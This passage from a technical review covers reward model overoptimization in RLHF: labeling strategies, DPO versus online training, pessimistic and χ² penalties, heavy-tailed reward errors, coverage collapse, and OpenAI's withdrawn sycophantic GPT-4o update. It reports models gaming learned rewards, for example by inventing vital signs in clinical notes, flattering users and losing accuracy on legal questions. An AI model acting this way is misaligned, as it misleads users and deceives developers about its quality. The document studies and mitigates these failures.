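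Dandapanthula and colleagues look for the best distribution from which to draw responses for labeling when nobody knows which responses are bad. They consider every reward function within a certain distance of the current learned reward. For each response, they take the highest probability that a policy optimized for any of these functions could give it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. They call the result the envelope. It has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any distribution. For a distribution ρ, this factor is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's highest probability to its probability under ρ. The largest ratio is at least the average ratio under ρ, which equals the sum of the highest probabilities whatever ρ is. The envelope reaches this minimum because its ratio is the same for every response.

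To sample from the envelope, developers can draw responses from the policy optimized for the current learned reward and accept rarer ones more often. This can be slow at high β. In one simulation, each accepted response would have required about 240,000 draws. Alternatively, they can train a model to produce such samples by adding a rarity bonus to the reward.

To see how many labels this saves, suppose 100 different bad responses share the 1%, and each label corrects the learned reward only for the response that received it. If β is high enough, about 1,540 labels from the envelope will find all 100 with 95% probability. With 7,000 labels from the reference policy, at least 12 bad responses remain uncorrected with 95% probability, and finding them all takes about 52,000 labels on average. For K bad responses with a total probability of ε, the number of labels needed grows like K·ln K for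 the envelope and (K/ε)·ln K for the reference policy. No distribution can improve on K·ln K by more than a constant factor.

This prediction matches the trivia experiment from the first section, where optimizing for an agreeable judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Dandapanthula and colleagues then replaced the judge's score with the truth for each labeled answer. After 256 labels, the error rate was 33.5% when the labeled answers were drawn from the reference policy and 2.1% when they were drawn from the envelope. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and over 14,000 from the reference policy. Many of those draws were repeats, though, which don't need to be labeled again. With 58 distinct labels, the error rate was 36.9% for the reference policy and 19.4% for the envelope, a smaller but still substantial difference.

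### Clinical notes and fresh labels

In a second experiment with a more realistic task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger Qwen model scored them for completeness. This judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, even invented ones. It gave full marks to a note that invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and figures for four other vital signs, when the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

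GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "true" quality ratings in place of physicians. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight rated notes. The researchers then trained the note-writing model with DPO on the revised judge's rankings. They repeated this three times for each source of labels. Before training, average quality was 0.651, and 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

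| Source of the eight rated notes | Quality after 64 updates | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality after 128 updates | Three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 0.658 | 1.0% |
| Optimized policy | 0.680 | 0.5% | – | – |

Labels from the envelope prevented the harm but hardly improved the notes over the originals. The labels in the last row came from a policy already optimized for the uncorrected judge. This simpler method did at least as well as the envelope, perhaps because the two methods had selected mostly the same notes (17 of 24).

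When developers alternate between training a policy and collecting fresh labels, each round labels the optimized policy's responses. This works less well if the reward model overrates different responses by different amounts. In a simulation, four rare bad responses had learned rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, while the good responses had a reward of zero. At β = 2, the optimized policy gives the bad response with reward 8 more than 99% of the time, so labeling its responses rarely reveals the other three. After 64 labels, the regret was still above 3.4, compared with less than 0.2 for the envelope.

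Further rounds would help. If the four bad responses are equally rare, correcting the first makes the second account for about 96% of responses, and correcting the second makes the third account for about half. Each round uncovers roughly one error and requires new labels and another training run. Rounds can also miss good responses that the reward model underrates, because the optimized policy rarely produces them.

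Sometimes the responses are fixed and developers can only choose which of them to label. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study this problem for multi-step tasks such as navigation. They bound the regret by the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the fixed data, so labeling cannot reduce it. The second is the uncertainty about rewards in the situations that the best policy would encounter. Since the best policy is unknown, their method uses the labels collected so far to estimate which situations are valuable, then labels uncertain cases that could lead to them.

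### Offline and online training

DPO and reinforcement learning also need different kinds of coverage when both start from the same comparisons, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO is offline, meaning it trains only on responses already in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, which is online, the policy generates new responses during training, and the reward model scores them without new human labels.

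Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two are each 0.01 too low. The difference between those two rewards is still exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But at β = 10 both responses' probabilities are too low by a factor of e^(−0.1), and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. No comparison in the data involves that response, so it could be arbitrarily bad. The KL penalty for giving it is infinite, but DPO never computes this penalty on the policy's own responses.

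Song and colleagues show that DPO's regret is at most proportional to s·G, where G is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability relative to π_ref. For reinforcement learning with bounded learned rewards, G only has to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref, so it can be much smaller.

Even with a KL divergence of 1, a response's probability can still rise from one in 570,000 under the reference policy to one in ten under the new policy. A limit on the average divergence therefore does not ensure that the data cover every response the policy will favour.

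Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses. This requires sampling new responses but not labeling them. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 compared with 69. Its win rate was still below published results for reinforcement learning. On MT-Bench, a test of general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so the penalty mainly prevented the drop in score seen with DPO.

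### Pessimism

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and trust it less where it may be wrong. Let C_π be the coverage measure C from above, computed for a policy π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the learned reward under π is at most s·√C_π. A pessimistic method picks the policy with the highest value of

average learned reward − s·√C_π.

This quantity never exceeds the policy's average true reward. For the best policy π*, it is at most 2s·√C below the average true reward. The chosen policy scores at least as high on this quantity as π* does, so its regret is at most 2s·√C, or 0.13 in the example with C = 10 and s = 0.02. Only the best policy needs good coverage, because the method penalizes the others for poor coverage. But the developers need to know s and every candidate's coverage, since both appear in the quantity the method maximizes.

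Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a practical method by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which equals (C_π − 1)/2. With β as the inverse of the penalty's strength, the optimized policy becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, β·(r̂(y) − λ)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a response now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. In the example with 1% bad responses, their share rises to 6% at β = 5 and 11% at β = 10, compared with 60% and 99.6% under the KL penalty. (The same β does not mean the same optimization pressure under both penalties, so this shows the difference in shape more than a fair contest.)

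To sample from this policy, the method draws up to n responses and accepts each with a probability that depends on its learned reward. Once n is large enough, increasing it further does not weaken the guarantee, and with the right β the guarantee matches the optimal s·√C up to a constant. In some cases, no β lets a KL penalty achieve this.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems with a small Phi-3 model. With a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but did not tune n.

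Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize individual responses instead of whole policies. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the squared error from the learned reward. For each question, they drew 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used each of three rules to select one.

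| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K questions. But on the two harder tests, picking the most typical response without using the reward model worked better than combining the reward with the penalty. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding a poor reward model. The penalty can also count against correct responses that are unusual, and it doesn't correct the scores of typical responses that the reward model overrates. The proof that the penalty improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified linear setting.

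### What developers can check

Developers can compute how much more likely a response is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy, because both models supply probabilities. They can also label a sample of the optimized policy's responses to estimate its true reward. Neither check measures how well the data cover the best policy, because the best policy is unknown. The best n and the best β both depend on that coverage and on the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know when n becomes too large, especially for each prompt separately. The envelope does not require knowing the best policy, but it assumes that the true reward is close to the learned one, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say "typically cannot be verified".

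Labels on responses from the reference policy are particularly weak evidence that rare errors are absent. If 1% of responses are bad, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none. At β = 10, a bad response with a learned reward one point above the rest makes up most of the optimized policy's output once its original share exceeds about 1 in 22,000. To be 95% confident that the share is lower, a developer would need about 66,000 labels with no bad responses among them.

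## Optimizing a learned reward harder

Developers who cannot rule out rare errors in advance can increase the optimization pressure in steps and measure the true reward at each step. Asking people every time is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons and then optimized a policy against each proxy.

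They measured pressure by d = √KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. The gain in gold reward followed these curves, with constants a and b for each proxy:

- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000,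 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold reward, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

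### Measurements since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

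Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developers have M comparisons. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then gain at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The K in the formula limits how strongly any policy can favour good responses. The other term reflects what the developers can know. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the best of n normal draws is about σ·√(2·ln n) above average, and the data contain no information about any other response.

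Because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 with p = 1 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM), since a larger budget cannot increase the guaranteed gain.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for each number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak. When noise changed a third of the labels, it explained 95–96%. A plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0% against 99.2%), so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

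The theory explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof gives each response its average true reward given the labels. Optimizing such a proxy cannot lower the expected true reward, but this guarantee does not extend to a trained network.

A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used their verdicts to train story-writing policies with online DPO. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the true preferences.

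The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. The table shows Elo ratings, as scored by the gold judge, for 4-billion-parameter policies trained with 4-billion-parameter judges.

| Judge | Peak rating | Rating after 460 steps |
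|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, trained | 803 | 501 |
| Reasoning, untrained | – | 542 |
| Verdict only, trained | 961 | – |

Training had raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but by step 460 the policy trained with it was behind the one trained with the untrained judge. On the usual Elo scale, a drop from 803 to 501 means the final policy would lose to its earlier version about 85% of the time.

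Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model, trained the same way as the smaller verdict-only judges, so the smaller ones may share some of its mistakes. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

Other experiments show that the same KL divergence can be safe for one model and harmful for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses. Policies with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from the reference without immediate collapse, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a similar divergence was severely overoptimized. Gao and colleagues had found earlier that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

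### Repeated rounds

Developers can also stop before the peak, collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k),

which is b·d·ln k more than a single round over the same distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far was the best way to use the data. Restarting from the original policy in every round was most robust, since policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

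### Light and heavy tails

Why does the true reward fall at all? Write the learned reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are independent and normal with mean zero, the average true reward of responses with a learned reward of u is

u·Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)),

which always rises with u. Gao and colleagues concluded that errors of this kind could not explain their falling curves.

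Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much the result of optimizing a learned reward depends on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, and light otherwise. They prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

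Suppose that the learned reward is V + X, where the true reward V and the error X are independent standard normal variables. Optimization at pressure β raises the average of each from 0 to β, so the true reward rises by half as much as the learned reward at any pressure. The KL divergence from the original distribution is β². At β = 2, the average learned reward has risen by 4 and the average true reward by 2, at a divergence of 4.

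Now let the error follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an example that Kwa and colleagues also use. Its tail probability shrinks like 1/x³. A policy can then give a small share of its responses extreme errors and leave everything else as it was:

| Share of responses with extreme errors | Size of those errors | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
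|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 1,000 | 15 | 0 | 0.15 | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 0.1% | above 100,000 | 150 | 0 | 0.027 | 9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01% | above 10 million | 1,500 | 0 | 0.0038 | 9 × 10¹² |

With an error tail like 1/x³, the learned reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. Raising an event's probability from q to a small share s adds about s·ln(s/q) to the divergence, and with this tail the logarithm grows much more slowly than the error. With a normal error, it would grow like the square of the error. In the normal example, raising the learned reward by 15 requires a divergence of at least 56, and doing so with the least divergence raises the true reward by 7.5.

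With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizer Z in the exponential formula is infinite, so the KL-penalized objective has no best policy. The policies in the table are only one family that scores well, and the outcome depends on how training searches for a policy. A language model with a length limit can also produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded. The result is still a warning if some responses have errors that are very large relative to their rarity.

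### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed.

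Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so they also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. An exploit of the kind in the table would need a far higher score or a far more likely response. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Also, because the true reward was unknown, the tests could measure only the learned reward, not its error.

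If real errors have light tails, some other assumption must fail in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect independence. In one of their examples, V is standard normal, and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher learned rewards then finds mostly the responses with large errors, so the true reward stays bounded. (They give its limit as 0. But a higher V makes a given total easier to reach, so the limit is 1.)

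Moving the errors to bad responses is enough to make the average true reward rise and then fall. Suppose the errors occur only when V lies between −2 and −1, and an optimizer keeps the responses whose learned reward is above a threshold. The average true reward is 1.6 at a threshold of 2, 0.5 at a threshold of 3 and −1.0 at a threshold of 4. At first the optimizer finds mostly good responses, but as the threshold rises, large errors become more common than very good responses. The error has a light tail here too, so a test for heavy tails would not detect the problem.

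### What KL and χ² penalties guarantee

A KL limit bounds the effect of errors only if the errors have a light tail. For a normal error with standard deviation σ under the reference policy, optimization can change the average error by at most σ·√(2·KL). The χ² divergence used by the pessimistic method (defined here without the factor of 1/2) gives the bound σ·√χ² for any error with finite variance. This bound covers the Student's t example. The last column of the table shows how quickly the χ² divergence grows in that example as the KL divergence vanishes.

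Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the true reward. Let c > 0 be the correlation between the learned and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c)·(learned gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²)).

To prove this, we shift and rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The learned reward minus c times the true reward then has variance 1 − c². The χ² bound above implies that optimization can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − c²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the guarantee. With c = 0.8, a learned gain of 1 and χ² = 2, the true gain is at least about 0.19.

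A positive bound rules out a fall in the true reward, but for some problems no policy has a positive bound. Developers also need to know c, and knowing that the average error is low is not enough. In the example where 1% of responses are bad and the reward model prefers them, the mean squared error is only 0.04 but the correlation is −1.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation c:

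true gain ≥ c·(learned gain) − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − (learned gain)²).

In the same example this gives 0.20, hardly an improvement. But if the learned gain of 1 requires a χ² divergence of only 1, the guarantee rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The last square root is then zero, which happens exactly when the policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor linear in its learned reward. A χ² penalty produces such a policy as long as no probability is pushed to zero. So for a single prompt, optimizing any reward model that is positively correlated with the true reward increases the true reward if the optimization pressure is low enough.

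The χ² penalty also discourages good responses that are rare. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of 0.08 but a χ² divergence of about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties in a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward. They tuned the strength of each penalty and trained five policies with each. The median true reward was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing χ² over KL.

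The choice of what to penalize mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the learned policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. These small changes added up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on individual actions left the true reward slightly below the reference policy's (−73.4 against −72.6, in thousands). A χ² penalty on how often the policy reached each situation and took each action there raised the true reward to −47.6.

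### Coverage collapse

Optimization can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study REINFORCE, the basic method behind most reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest case, each response y has its own adjustable score, and its probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of that score. A training step changes the score in proportion to

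π(y)·(r(y) − average reward),

so common responses move faster than rare ones.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. The average reward is 0.82. The best response's score rises in proportion to 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, and the second-best response's in proportion to 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward rises to 0.822, but the best response's probability falls to 9.95%.

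The loss is small here, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem where it is extreme. The starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six, so best-of-n would find it within a few draws. Before REINFORCE settles within ε of the highest possible reward, that probability falls to about exp(−k/√ε) for some constant k, so dividing ε by four doubles the exponent. The average reward rises during this collapse and then stalls, because a response the policy almost never gives hardly affects the next step. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the inverse of the probability of the best response.

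Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse, where coverage means how readily the policy produces the best responses. A KL penalty towards the starting policy does not prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak enough to let the final policy move far from the start, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the collapse has happened.

The proposed remedy is to train with a strong penalty for a while, make the current policy the new reference, and repeat. If training solved each round exactly, T rounds at pressure β would give a policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(Tβ·r(y)). The best response's probability would never fall, and the reward would be within ln(C)/(Tβ) of the maximum, where C is the average number of draws from the starting policy needed to get a best response.

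The proof allows approximate solutions, but they must be very close to exact. For C = 6, β = 1 and a final shortfall of 0.05, it requires 50 rounds, each solved to within a KL divergence of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of its exact solution. On at least 77% of prompts, the policy's probability of giving a best response then never falls below half its starting value.

These guarantees assume training on the true reward. With a learned reward, resetting the reference removes the limit that the original reference imposed. In the example with 1% bad responses, ten exact rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 10, which produces almost only bad responses. Yet the KL divergence from the latest reference could look modest in every round. A developer who resets the reference therefore needs to track the distance from the original policy or correct the reward model between rounds.

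### Evidence from a deployed system

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

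OpenAI's withdrawn update shows that a model can do well on a developer's proxies and still behave in a way the developer rejects. The update can't be placed on an overoptimization curve, because OpenAI published no measure of true reward at different levels of optimization pressure. By OpenAI's account, it had also changed the proxy, which is different from optimizing a fixed one harder. It is unclear how much true reward the update lost, or by whose standard, because ratings combine the judgments of users who want different things. One withdrawn update is also little evidence of how often such failures occur, because the public hears mainly about the ones users notice.

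Controlled experiments can supply the missing measurement, as Dandapanthula and colleagues did with trivia questions. *Better Call Reward* (2026) also did this with legal questions, using GRPO to train a model on a proxy reward. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also grew longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

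The decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If that figure described whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy since the start of training to about 6 percentage points, so it is probably an average per token, which would add up to about 2 over a 300-token answer. A developer who compared it with the whole-response divergences in the curves above would greatly underestimate how much the model had changed.
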